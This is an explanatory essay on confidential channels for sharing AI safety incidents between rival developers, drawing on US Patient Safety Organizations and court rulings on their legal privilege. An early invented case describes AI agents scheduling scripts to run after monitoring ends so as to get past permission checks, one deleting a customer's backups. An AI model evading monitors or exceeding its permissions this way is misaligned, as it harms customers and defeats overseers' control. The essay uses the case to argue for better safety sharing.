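# Confidential safety-information sharing among competing AI developers

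## What a confidential channel between rivals is, and the argument for one

A confidential channel for AI safety information lets competing AI developers tell each other about failures, near misses and attacks without making them public. The firms may exchange reports directly or send them to an intermediary, which removes identifying details, analyses the reports and returns lessons to its members. In US health care, Patient Safety Organizations act as intermediaries under a 2005 federal law. AI developers have an early channel in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members signed a sharing agreement in March 2025.

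Calls for more extensive sharing are now common. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI wants incident reporting like that already used in aviation and medicine, according to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026). For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what would most improve the security of AI. Information and incident sharing ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage.

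### A fault that rivals probably share

Alder, an invented developer, runs several thousand AI agents on its own software and on its customers'. A second model, the monitor, reads every command an agent issues and flags the suspicious ones. An engineer notices that the monitor doesn't cover scheduled jobs. An agent can write a script and set it to run at three in the morning, after the agent's session has closed and monitoring has ended. She searches the logs and finds that agents have done this 40 times in six weeks to get past permission checks. One script deleted a customer's backups. Another would have deleted a second customer's backups if the server hadn't been down for maintenance that night. Fixing the monitor takes two days. Alder's engineers know from conferences and former colleagues that at least three rivals build their monitors in much the same way.

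Somebody at Alder suggests telling its rivals about the fault. The lawyers object that the customer who lost the backups may sue, that an email describing the fault would be the first exhibit, and that antitrust authorities scrutinize regular technical correspondence between competitors. The security staff warn that attackers could use a written description to exploit the fault until every rival has fixed it. The sales staff are competing with two of those rivals for a bank's business that month, and they doubt that either would do the same for Alder. Alder fixes its monitor and keeps quiet, and in the spring one of the rivals loses a hospital's records in the same way.

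### The terms

The deleted backups are an *incident*, an event in which an AI system, or an attack on one, caused harm or materially raised the risk of harm. The job that failed because the server was down is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared legal definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found that the EU's AI Act ties "serious incident" mainly to harm that has already happened. Most of the incident categories in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI models, require death, injury or catastrophic harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring and so materially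 raises the risk of catastrophe. Alder would probably not have to report its failed job under either law.

That gap matters because near misses are much more common than harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses may outnumber harmful events by up to 300 to one. They claim only that AI near misses would be similarly valuable if AI fails in similar proportions.

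The remaining terms concern who can get Alder's account of the fault and what they may do with it. *Discovery* is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents. The customer's lawyers would use it to ask for every message in which an Alder employee mentioned scheduled jobs. *Confidentiality* is a duty not to disclose information. A rival that had promised confidentiality could not pass Alder's report to a journalist, but would still have to hand it over if a court ordered it to. *Privilege* is a legal rule that keeps information out of lawsuits, even when a court would otherwise order its production. If Alder's report were privileged, the customer could still sue over the backups but could not obtain the report. Two firms can create confidentiality by contract, but only a legislature or the courts can create a privilege.

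A *use restriction* lets a regulator receive a report but not use it to punish the reporter. A state agency, for example, could read Alder's account and warn other firms, but could not use it to fine Alder. *De-identification* means removing details that would reveal who reported or who was involved. An intermediary would remove the names of Alder, its customer and its product, and pass on only that monitors of a certain design miss scheduled jobs. This does not always work. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that readers may be able to infer the developer from the evaluations it ran.

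### Sharing, reporting, disclosure and response

Telling rivals is only one thing Alder could do with what it knows. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief published in May, separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange of safety knowledge. Incident reporting is formally notifying a government body of an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law or an agreement requires it. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it. The brief does not cover public disclosure, which Wei and Heim list separately from sharing as something that can follow a report.

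| Activity | When | Who learns | Purpose | In Alder's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing between firms | Continuously | Other developers, sometimes researchers and governments | Collective learning and prevention | Alder tells three rivals to check their scheduled jobs |
| Incident reporting | After a qualifying event, by a deadline | A regulator or other authority | Oversight | Alder notifies an agency of the deleted backups, if a law requires it |
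| Public disclosure | When the firm chooses or a law demands it | Anyone | Letting customers and the public judge the firm | Alder publishes an account of the fault |
| Incident response | As soon as the firm identifies the incident | The firm's own teams and those affected | Containment and repair | Alder stops the jobs, restores the data and rewrites the monitor |

A confidential channel belongs in the first row. Alder could not use one to meet a duty to notify the regulator, and notifying the regulator would not by itself inform Alder's three rivals. The Frontier Model Forum also keeps the two separate. It told a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

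The Forum argues in its brief that if taking part in a sharing forum can trigger a duty to report, organisations "will rationally limit what they share". It therefore wants precise, narrow triggers for mandatory reports and a voluntary route for near misses and other early signs. The Forum's members are among the companies that would have to file the mandatory reports, so they have their own reasons to want narrow triggers. But Wei and Heim, researchers at RAND, reached a similar division after studying nine safety-critical industries. Few reporting systems in those industries pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs. People will not use a voluntary system that sends reports straight to a regulator if they expect fines.

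### The argument in five premises

Kolt and colleagues set out most of the case for a channel in 2024, before the Forum's members had signed their agreement. They proposed that developers report incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities to governments, to independent experts and to one another. Details of how a firm trains its models would go only to governments. Only developers that contributed reports would receive them. Rivals' copies could omit the reporter's name, and regulation could shield firms from liability arising from participation.

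Later writers have added to the proposal, mainly on its legal side. The full argument is for a channel with legal protection that AI developers do not now have, and it depends on all five of its premises. The argument for a more modest channel might hold even if one premise were false. For example, if firms turned out to share freely without a legal privilege, the privilege would be unnecessary but the channel would still be useful.

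1. *AI developers hold safety information that their rivals lack and could use.* Gekker and colleagues write that failures and attacks discovered by one organisation often remain unknown to the others until they recur. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes developers with detailed logs of their own systems' failures and outside databases that cover more firms but have only public information to work from. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even where the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The premise would be false if most faults were peculiar to one firm's systems, or if rivals already learned of the common ones by other routes, such as published research.

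2. *Fear of lawsuits, regulators, antitrust law and lost advantage keeps them from sharing it.* Kolt and colleagues name four deterrents: leaking intellectual property, damage to reputation, legal liability, and the risk of exposing oneself while competitors stay out. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter firms even if the concern has no good legal basis. Liability may discourage firms from keeping records at all. A note from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, suggests that product liability for software could make it harder for companies to collect incidents, and observes that many gather complaints and bug reports without labelling them as harm. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge the legal barriers but put the main difficulty elsewhere, in the lack of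 institutions and technical systems for sharing. Evidence that firms stay silent for that reason, because nobody has the job of sending or receiving reports, would refute the premise.

3. *Legal protection would remove enough of that fear.* ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that reporting systems without legally backed confidentiality end up holding mostly what the media have already covered. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors in AI models, makes a related complaint about the Forum's agreement, which in its view lacks the legal protection that competitively sensitive information requires. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were safe from discovery, though that is a statement of intention,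 and from individuals rather than companies.

People disagree about how much firms have to fear. One commentator told Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that incident reporting could open firms to litigation. A representative of the Future Society, a non-profit, answered that a firm which took part and acted on what it learned would have documents to prove its diligence. That defence works only if the firm can show the documents to the court, which a privilege might prevent. A privilege would answer the first objection of Alder's lawyers but not the concerns of the sales staff, who would need de-identification and some assurance that rivals were contributing too. The premise fails if firms that receive legal protection report no more than they did without it.

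4. *Members would turn shared reports into fixes.* Collecting information about incidents does not in itself reduce risk, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. After the report somebody has to investigate, classify and analyse the event, then design a remedy, carry it out and check that it works, and Wei and Heim judge that in AI this cycle is not yet mature. They also note that developers can patch a security hole, whereas unsafe behaviour in a model is probabilistic and harder to correct. Alder's fault is the easy kind, since a rival need only extend its monitor to cover scheduled jobs. Time is short as well: Gekker and colleagues expect that some vulnerabilities will cease to matter within months as models and their uses change. A well-supplied channel whose members changed nothing, or changed it too late, would show the premise to be wrong.

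5. *The gain would exceed the cost of keeping the information from courts and the public.* The customer who lost its backups may need Alder's report to prove what went wrong, and the bank choosing a supplier would like to read it too. Wei and Heim describe manufacturers who used protective orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects out of public view. Outside pressure can also prevent harm. They cite a study in which laws requiring firms to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because the laws deterred careless practice. The premise would be false if lawsuits and publicity, left to operate on the same information, would have prevented or compensated more harm than the sharing did.

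## How a Patient Safety Organization works

American hospitals once had much the same reasons as Alder for keeping quiet about their mistakes. A written account of how a patient was harmed could help the patient's lawyers, and the doctor or nurse who gave it could face a disciplinary board. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, estimated in *To Err Is Human* that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. *Patient Safety Organization Information*, an early guide from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), traces the 2005 law to that report and to the need it exposed for better data on harmful events.

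State peer-review laws already gave hospitals some protection by keeping doctors' evaluations of their colleagues' work out of court. In *Beyond Quality and Safety*, the health lawyer Suchyta (2020) writes that most of these laws had a limited scope, that they often covered only review inside hospitals, and that they did not protect information once it left the organisation. A hospital that told another hospital what it had learned from an error therefore risked losing the protection.

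Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, which became law in July 2005 and added a single federal privilege on top of the state laws. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the detailed rules in November 2008, and the first Patient Safety Organizations (PSOs) then began work.

### One medication error, step by step

A nurse at Eastfield, a fictional hospital, gives a patient heparin, a blood thinner, at ten times the strength the doctor ordered. The two strengths come in vials with almost identical labels, and the ward keeps them in the same drawer. The patient bleeds, needs a transfusion and recovers.

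The nurse writes the dose and the bleeding in the patient's chart, then fills in a separate event report. The law treats the two documents differently. The chart is an original record, which the patient's lawyers can still obtain. The event report enters Eastfield's *patient safety evaluation system*, the Act's term for everything a hospital does to collect, manage and analyse information for a PSO. The system is more a set of procedures than a piece of software. Suchyta writes that most hospitals run it through a working group drawn from their existing safety and quality committees, with written policies on what goes into it.

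Eastfield records the date on which the report enters the system. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Patient Safety Organizations and Patient Safety Work Product* (2008), a report documented this way already counts as *patient safety work product*, which the Act makes privileged and confidential. The working group interviews the nurse and the pharmacist and writes an analysis that identifies the labels and the shared drawer as the causes, and this analysis is also work product. Eastfield can remove the event report from the system to use it for another purpose, but only before sending it to the PSO, and the report loses its protection once removed. Putting a copy of the chart into the system does not protect the chart. Courts have disagreed about whether some less clear-cut documents are protected.

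The Act, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, also bars Eastfield from dismissing the nurse or denying her a promotion because she reported in good faith. This protection does not excuse the error.

Eastfield has a contract with a PSO and sends it the report and the analysis. The PSO can compare this error with others only if hospitals describe events in the same terms, so AHRQ publishes standard definitions and questions called the *Common Formats*. AHRQ's *Dashboard Information* explains that a generic module sorts every event into one of three types, and further modules collect detail on six subjects, including falls, blood products and medication. Eastfield's error is an incident, which means any event that reaches a patient, whether or not it causes harm. It would have been a near miss if a colleague had spotted the wrong vial in time. The two vials lying side by side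 in the drawer are an unsafe condition.

Use of the Common Formats is voluntary. To use them, a hospital whose software has its own categories must match those categories to AHRQ's field by field, as the University of California did for its medical centres in *CHPSO Report Parameters Update*. In a 2023 survey, 23 of the 44 PSOs that worked with hospitals received reports in some version of the formats, according to the HHS inspector general's review, *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025). Of the five PSOs that the inspector general's staff also interviewed, four had modified the formats and one did not use them, so even these five may not hold comparable data.

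The PSO's analysts then look for similar reports. Eastfield, knowing only about its own error, could attribute it to one tired nurse. If the PSO has a dozen reports from seven hospitals about the same two vials, the labels are the more likely cause. Finding such patterns across hospitals is the main advantage of an intermediary, and it depends on having many reports. The median PSO in the survey worked with 47 hospitals and the largest with 946. CHPSO, a PSO that began among California's hospitals, received 375,472 reports in 2019.

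Many PSOs also hold closed meetings, called *safe tables*, where staff from different hospitals discuss cases. The federal rules do not use the term, but they make the meetings possible. A PSO may pass a report to other hospitals that report to it, and one hospital may pass a report to another, after removing direct identifiers of the providers involved, such as names, telephone numbers, licence numbers and photographs. The town and the date can stay in. If Eastfield's pharmacist wants to present the case openly as Eastfield's, every provider identified in the account must first agree in writing. Either way, the account stays privileged after it is shared, because the Act provides that a permitted disclosure does not waive the privilege, a protection that state peer-review laws had failed to provide.

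To be a PSO, an organization must also give hospitals direct feedback and help. Of the 44 PSOs in the survey, 39 offered support in analysing harmful events. Eastfield's PSO might report that three other hospitals moved the stronger vials from ward drawers to the pharmacy, and recommend that Eastfield do the same.

### The national database

Finally, the PSO can send the report to the federal government, though few PSOs do. AHRQ's *How Does the NPSD Work?* describes the process. The PSO submits the report in the Common Formats to the PSO Privacy Protection Center, a contractor that removes information that could identify the patient, the hospital or the nurse. The contractor sends the rest to the Network of Patient Safety Databases (NPSD), and AHRQ publishes the totals. AHRQ and the rest of HHS never see the identifiable version.

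The network held 3,766,017 events at the end of 2025, according to AHRQ's *Generic Dashboard*. They all come from PSOs that chose to contribute, so they cannot show how often any kind of error happens. Between 2010 and 2022, only three to 13 PSOs contributed in any one year. Federal figures for 2022 differ, with HHS OIG giving 200,110 reports and AHRQ's *NPSD Chartbooks* 59,565. Both are well below the 500,000 a year that one PSO told OIG it collects alone.

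Experts told HHS OIG that the published analysis consists mostly of broad trends, such as the types of event that occurred. Eastfield's error would add one to the count of medication reports, which had reached 486,543 by the end of 2023. Another hospital would be much more likely to hear about the blue labels from its PSO than from the published analysis.

### Who may run a PSO, and who pays

A company, a non-profit, a public body or a hospital chain can become a PSO. The rules exclude health insurers and any organisation they own or control. They also exclude bodies that license, accredit or regulate health-care providers, and bodies that run compulsory reporting systems. This is probably because a hospital would hesitate to confide in an organisation that could cut its payments or revoke its licence. A regulator or accreditor, but not an insurer, may still set up a separate unit as a PSO,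 provided that the two share no staff and the parent does not push hospitals to report to it. A hospital chain that runs its own PSO must keep the reports separate from the rest of the business.

Applicants certify to AHRQ that they meet 15 requirements. Eight are activities, such as analysing reports, keeping them secure and giving feedback. The other seven concern the organisation itself. For example, safety must be its main business, its staff must include licensed medical professionals, and it must have contracts with at least two different providers in every 24-month period. A PSO that has other dealings with a client must disclose them, and HHS publishes its finding on whether the PSO can still do the work fairly. Each listing lasts three years.

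AHRQ mostly relies on applicants' own statements when deciding whether to list them as PSOs. Its *Supporting Statement Part A* (2024) estimates that it receives about 11 new applications a year and that each takes about 18 hours to complete. After listing a PSO, AHRQ has stronger powers. It may visit the PSO without notice, read its records, including the hospitals' reports, and remove it from the list.

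PSOs get no federal money for their work, so hospitals, trade associations or the parent company pay for it. CHPSO, for instance, was free to members of the California Hospital Association and charged others a nominal fee. AHRQ estimates that the listing forms and the Common Formats cost the government about $1.37 million a year, and that an organisation using the formats spends 100 hours a year on them.

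Joining is voluntary, but hospitals have outside reasons to join. *About PSOs*, from the Illinois hospital association (IHA), explains that insurers selling plans on the federal health-insurance marketplaces may contract with a hospital of more than 50 beds only if it works with a PSO or runs its own equivalent safety programme. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, now asks hospitals to declare whether they work with a PSO and will publish their scores. From the 2027 fiscal year, it pays less to hospitals that do not answer.

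HHS OIG counted 108 listed PSOs in 2023, and several have left since. AHRQ removed MedExpress PSO when its listing expired in December 2025. CHPSO, one of the oldest and largest PSOs, gave up its status in March 2026, according to a notice in AHRQ's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2026). symplr PSO did the same in April, according to PolicyRisk's *Symplr PSO Says Goodbye*. Reports that a PSO received while it was listed stay protected after it leaves. The PSO must transfer them to another PSO with the hospital's approval, return them or, if it cannot return them, destroy them.

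### Who else may see a report

Confidentiality has a long list of exceptions. These are the main ones in the federal rules:

| Recipient | Condition |
|---|---|
| The hospital's own PSO, or hospitals under the same ownership | The purpose is patient safety |
| Other PSOs, and other hospitals | The sender removes the providers' direct identifiers |
| The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or a manufacturer that must report to it | The report concerns a product that the FDA regulates |
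| The hospital's accreditor | The hospital volunteers the report, and any other provider in it agrees or is unnamed |
| Researchers | HHS has approved or funded the project |
| The hospital's lawyers and accountants | They pass it to nobody else |
| Police | The sender reasonably believes that the event was a crime and that the police need the report |
| A criminal court | A judge reads it in private and finds evidence of a crime that is material and not reasonably available elsewhere |
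| HHS | It needs the report to enforce the Act or medical-privacy law, or to decide on a PSO's listing |
| Anyone | The report meets a stricter standard of de-identification |

Eastfield could use the FDA exception to tell the heparin's maker about its labels. To meet the stricter standard in the last row, the sender can have a statistical expert confirm that the risk of identification is very small. Alternatively, it can remove the direct identifiers, exact dates, most geographic detail below state level and any other unique code, as long as it knows of no way the recipient could still work out the source. A report released this way is no longer privileged or confidential.

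Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses an identifiable report outside these exceptions faces a civil penalty for each act. Congress set the maximum at $10,000 in 2005, and inflation adjustments have raised it to $15,846, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Penalty adjustment and table*. The HHS Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule and can start an investigation without a complaint. AHRQ's estimate allows for only one complaint a year, which may be because breaches are rare or because the people whose information leaks seldom find out.

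### What a PSO cannot do

A PSO has no power over the hospitals it serves. It cannot compel Eastfield to report the heparin error or any other. It has no right to enter the ward and inspect the drawer, so it knows only what Eastfield tells it. It cannot fine the hospital, and it would break the law if it named Eastfield publicly without permission. It can recommend moving the vials, but Eastfield's managers can leave them where they are.

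AHRQ does not make up for this. ASHRM's *Patient Safety Tip Sheet*, a guide for hospital risk managers, points out that the government takes no part in PSOs' work with hospitals. AHRQ cannot even require a PSO to send data to the national network.

State health departments, Medicare and the accreditors keep their power to compel hospitals. Wei and Heim found that other industries also keep learning and accountability in separate systems. The Federal Register's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008), the notice that accompanied the final rules, explains that other bodies cannot demand a hospital's work product, but that the original records behind it mostly remain available to meet other reporting duties. A state inspector who hears about the bleeding can therefore ask for the patient's chart and look in the drawer. Eastfield's accreditor can also do its own review, but it may not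 ask what the hospital told its PSO.

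## What the health-care privilege covers and how courts have read it

Suppose Eastfield's patient sues over the heparin, and the patient's lawyer asks for every document about the error. Which documents the hospital must hand over depends on the 2005 Act's definition of patient safety work product. Judges have disagreed for more than a decade about how that definition applies to reports that a hospital sends to its PSO but that state law also requires it to write.

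### The test

Under the U.S. Code, information can become work product in three ways:

1. A hospital or other provider prepares it for reporting to a PSO, and reports it.
2. A PSO develops it in the course of its safety work.
3. It reveals or forms part of the deliberations or analysis of a patient safety evaluation system, or reveals that the hospital reported something through one.

Information of the first two kinds must also be able to improve safety or the quality of care. According to HHS's guidance on the definition, *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016), most of a hospital's work product comes from preparing reports for its PSO.

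The privilege never covers a patient's medical record, billing and discharge information, or any other original record. It also doesn't cover information the hospital collects, keeps or develops separately from its evaluation system, even if the hospital sends a copy to the patient safety organization (PSO). With narrow exceptions, privileged information is protected from subpoenas, discovery, freedom-of-information requests and use in professional disciplinary hearings, even if state law provides otherwise.

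Protection therefore depends largely on why somebody wrote a document. In an HHS example, a routine duty roster showing which staff were present at an incident has no protection, but a list of those staff that the hospital draws up afterwards so that its PSO can study staffing may be work product. Witnesses' written accounts may be privileged if the hospital took them for the PSO, but have no protection under the Act if it took them to prepare for a claim.

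The heparin error could leave Eastfield with these five documents:

| Document | Privileged under the Act? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's chart | No | It is an original medical record, wherever the hospital keeps it |
| The nurse's incident form | Depends on other law | She wrote it for the PSO, but state rules may require the hospital to keep a form like it |
| The working group's root-cause analysis | Yes | The hospital prepared it for the PSO and sent it |
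| The report to the state health department | No | The hospital wrote it to meet a legal duty |
| An email between two managers | Depends on its content | Only an email that belongs to the work of the evaluation system qualifies |

The root-cause analysis will probably quote the patient's chart. Justice Burke explained in *Daley v. Teruel* (2018), an Illinois appeal, that quoting the chart doesn't let the patient obtain the analysis or make the chart itself privileged.

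State law may give the state report some protection. By November 2014, 26 states and the District of Columbia ran reporting systems for harmful events, and HHS notes that Pennsylvania and Maine keep the reports confidential by law. Maine also requires hospitals to send the state a root-cause analysis of the most serious events, and they can't rely on the federal privilege for the version they send.

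Suppose the head pharmacist and the director of nursing both sit on the working group, and one emails the other that the shared drawer caused the error. That email is deliberation within the evaluation system, so it would probably be privileged even if nobody sent it to the PSO. The Act doesn't protect an email about how much the patient might sue for.

### When the law requires the same report

Incident reports have caused most of the disputes over the privilege. Luvetta Goff died in January 2011 of complications from elective spine surgery at the University of Kentucky Hospital. A surgical nurse entered a report in the hospital's evaluation system the same day, and Goff's estate requested that report when it sued the surgeons. No other incident report existed, because staff could create one only through the web-based system of the patient safety organization (PSO), which automatically sent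 every report to the PSO every 45 days.

The trial judge ordered the hospital to produce the nurse's report. An appeals court then narrowed the order, ruling that the privilege covered only documents containing a "self-examining analysis". In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Justice Scott rejected that limit, which the appeals court had taken indirectly from a Senate report on a bill that never passed, but he also held that the nurse's report was not privileged. Kentucky requires hospitals to keep incident investigation reports, and he reasoned that a hospital could not make such a report privileged by filing it only in the system it used for its PSO. He wrote that a trial judge should read the report in private and release whatever a state-mandated report would normally contain.

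Only two other justices fully joined Scott's opinion, so it did not bind later courts. Justice Abramson, dissenting, agreed that the estate was entitled to the information but thought it should come from the hospital's state-mandated records. She expected hospitals to avoid PSOs if judges could sift through the data they sent.

HHS issued its guidance in May 2016, while a second Kentucky case was pending. The department had found hospitals misusing the Act in two ways. Some kept a legally required record only in their evaluation system and then refused to disclose it. Others made the required record elsewhere, put a copy in the system, destroyed the original and claimed the copy was privileged. HHS therefore treated any legally required record as an original record, wherever the hospital keeps it. It advised hospitals to run two systems, one for the PSO and one for their legal duties.

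In a *Supplemental Brief* (2016) to the US Supreme Court, hospitals' lawyers accused HHS of rewriting the privilege under the pretence of clarifying it, and predicted that few providers would risk litigation for such doubtful protection. Medical Economics reported that organisations representing providers disagreed about how to interpret the guidance.

The second Kentucky case concerned Eva Louise Nall, who died after keyhole surgery. Her husband asked Baptist Health Richmond for all incident reports, root-cause analyses and "reports of any nature" about her. The trial judge ordered the hospital to produce everything it had not created for the "sole purpose" of disclosure to a PSO. In *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse* (2016), Justice Keller set that order aside and looked for a middle ground between the two sides in the Goff case. If a hospital has met its state reporting duties,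 a judge has no reason to look inside its evaluation system. If it hasn't, the judge may read the documents in private and release the information that state-mandated reports usually contain. The hospital has to prove that it complied, and if it fails, the patient has to establish what such reports usually contain.

Florida's constitution gives patients a stronger claim. Amendment 7 entitles them to see records of any "adverse medical incident", which, in the definition Scott quotes, includes mistakes that could have caused injury but didn't. Jean Charles sued Southern Baptist Hospital for malpractice and asked for such records. The hospital produced some "occurrence reports" and withheld others that it kept in its evaluation system, according to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service.

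The Florida Supreme Court ruled for Charles in January 2017. State law required the hospital to create and keep the reports, so they were not work product. According to Justia's summary, *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017), the court also held that a hospital could not keep records from patients by choosing where to file them. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida (2017) then asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether a state could treat information as "separate" from the system that held it. The hospitals' best argument from the Act's wording is that a report held only in the evaluation system does not, in the ordinary sense, exist separately from it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2017. *Peer Review Not Protected*, a note on the outcome by the law firm Baker Donelson, concluded that Florida hospitals would in effect have to create a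 report solely for a PSO to keep it privileged.

### From "sole purpose" to the text of the Act

Ingalls Memorial Hospital in Illinois passed that stricter test. Rosalie Galmore Jones's estate alleged that the hospital had failed to monitor and treat her blood glucose over two days in November 2013. The estate sought two incident reviews and a file on a complaint by Jones's daughter. A trial judge ordered the hospital to disclose parts of these records. The hospital refused, accepted a contempt finding and a $1 fine so that it could appeal, and won.

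Justice Burke relied on a sworn statement by the hospital's lawyer that staff had prepared the documents "solely" for the PSO. The estate hadn't rebutted the statement, so the court had to accept it. The timing also supported the hospital's position, because staff had created the documents more than two weeks after the events. The estate pointed out that Illinois requires hospitals to report certain harmful events to the state within 30 days, but the lawyer had sworn that nobody had reported these documents to any agency other than the PSO.

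In 2024 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the Act contains no sole-purpose test. Tara Loux, a surgeon whom the BayCare hospital group had dismissed after surgical errors, sued it for discrimination and sought its files on colleagues who had made errors and kept their jobs. These were "quality files", which described each event and the reviewers' opinion of it, and logs of the complaints that had led to them. The trial judge ordered BayCare to hand over the files and logs because it also used them for internal peer review and because, in his view, state law required them.

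Judge Brasher, in *In re BayCare Medical Group, Inc.* (2024), found no support for that reasoning in the Act. The phrase "solely for reporting" came from a table in the 2016 guidance, which isn't law and contradicted HHS's binding 2008 rule. Under that rule, a hospital may use work product internally for any purpose, including discipline. BayCare had also followed HHS's advice by writing its state reports separately, in the state's own portal, and keeping its copies outside the evaluation system. Brasher distinguished the Charles case, where Florida law gave patients a right to the records, because Loux claimed no such right.

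Brasher told the trial judge to decide whether each file was privileged by asking whether it reflected deliberation or analysis within the evaluation system and whether any exclusion applied. The trial judge read the files in private and upheld the privilege that July, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital's Patient Safety Data* (2024).

Callahan and Bedeaux welcomed the decision with the words "at long last" in *11th Circuit Rejects 'Sole Purpose' Argument as Basis for Denying Privilege Protections*. Callahan had represented hospital and medical associations that supported the hospital in the Illinois appeal. But the decision has limited reach because patients usually bring malpractice claims in state courts, which don't have to follow the Eleventh Circuit.

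Florida appeals judges had already begun ruling in hospitals' favor. In *Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare v. Wiles*, Nordby (2022) held that a hospital employee's safety event report was privileged and that the federal Act overrode Amendment 7. His court asked the Florida Supreme Court to consider whether that was right. In 2023 the same appeals court protected a report about a visitor's slip and fall, although she had never been a patient (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Hospital's Slip & Fall Report Protected From Discovery*, 2023).

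Kentucky's courts returned to the question in December 2025. Marietta Jones, a patient in a Paducah hospital with symptoms of liver disease, broke her hip in May 2022 when she fell on her way to the bathroom. Her illness had left her confused, and she had no memory of the fall. Her medical record did not explain where or how it happened. The hospital had an eight-page incident report and a 40-page root-cause analysis, and claimed both were privileged.

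In *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen* (2025), Justice Bisig held that Jones could obtain the incident report but not the root-cause analysis. Kentucky requires hospitals to have effective procedures for tracking incidents, and this hospital's procedure was for nurses to complete a report before the end of the shift in which a patient fell. The report was therefore not privileged, even though the hospital had also prepared it for its PSO and sent it there. All of the root-cause analysis was privileged, including the facts in it, which the trial judge had wanted to release because Jones could not get them from her chart.

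This reading of the exclusion is broad, because the state rule required only a way of tracking incidents and the hospital's own policy supplied the form. HHS points out that Medicare also requires hospitals to track harmful events. If courts elsewhere treated that duty the way Kentucky's treated the state rule, first reports of harm could lose the privilege across most of the country. A hospital could still try to protect a fuller account by writing a short form for the regulator and a separate report for the PSO.

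### The patients' case

A patient who was unconscious or confused can't say what happened and may have to rely on a chart that the hospital's staff wrote. In the Illinois case, the estate complained that the records it had received contained almost nothing about the most important issues over a period of about seven hours. It suggested that the hospital had put the missing information in the privileged documents. Justice Burke would not assume so without evidence. A hospital that keeps poor records can lose its licence, as Burke pointed out, but that penalty would not help the estate prove its claim.

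Patients also struggle to challenge a claim of privilege, because the claim often depends on the hospital's own account of why it wrote a document they haven't seen. The estate's lawyer in Illinois said this was why he had not answered the hospital's statement. The Kentucky judges were more sceptical in 2025. They compared a similar statement with the hospital's falls policy and the hospital's own description of the report, and decided that the report was an ordinary record of an incident.

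The hospitals reply that the privilege covers documents, and that the facts behind them remain open to discovery. Bisig noted that Jones could still send the hospital written questions, request other documents and question witnesses under oath. One caregiver was with Jones when she fell. Brasher made the same point to Loux, and warned that BayCare might lose the privilege if it cited the files in its own defence.

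This reply is strongest when a witness remembers the event clearly. But Jones's case reached Kentucky's highest court three and a half years after her fall, and by then a caregiver's memory is a poor substitute for a report written the same day. Some information may also have no other source. Eastfield's patient could question the nurse and find out where the vials were kept, but could not obtain a PSO warning that seven hospitals had reported the same mix-up. If Eastfield had received that warning before the error and done nothing, the warning could be the most damaging evidence in the case.

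Both sides mostly accept that the Act should let patients keep getting the kinds of records they could get before 2005. On that principle, a hospital can withhold a root-cause analysis that it wrote only because it has a PSO, but not an incident report that it would have written anyway. Kentucky's appeals court applied this reasoning to Jones's fall, finding that the incident report would have existed without the root-cause analysis because the report had triggered the analysis. Other rulings are harder to reconcile with the principle. For example, the Illinois hospital would probably have made some record of the daughter's complaint even if PSOs had never existed.

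### How much fear the privilege removes

The argument for an AI channel assumes (premise 3) that legal protection would remove enough of the fear that keeps firms silent. The health-care privilege has protected the analysis of errors fairly well. Courts upheld it for the incident reviews in Illinois, BayCare's quality files and the root-cause analysis in Paducah. It is weakest for the first factual account of an incident, which staff write within hours and a patient safety organization (PSO) needs before it can look for a pattern. A Kentucky nurse who writes that account has to assume that the patient's lawyer may read it. A privilege for AI developers would have the same weakness wherever a law such as California's SB 53 already requires incident reports.

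Even a perfectly secure privilege can only ensure that telling the PSO about an error gives the patient no new evidence. To get that assurance, hospitals have had to keep two sets of records, train staff to use the right one and sometimes litigate for years. The Kentucky Court of Appeals (2017) counted three opinions in three years in which the state's supreme court had "grappled" with how the Act fitted Kentucky law.

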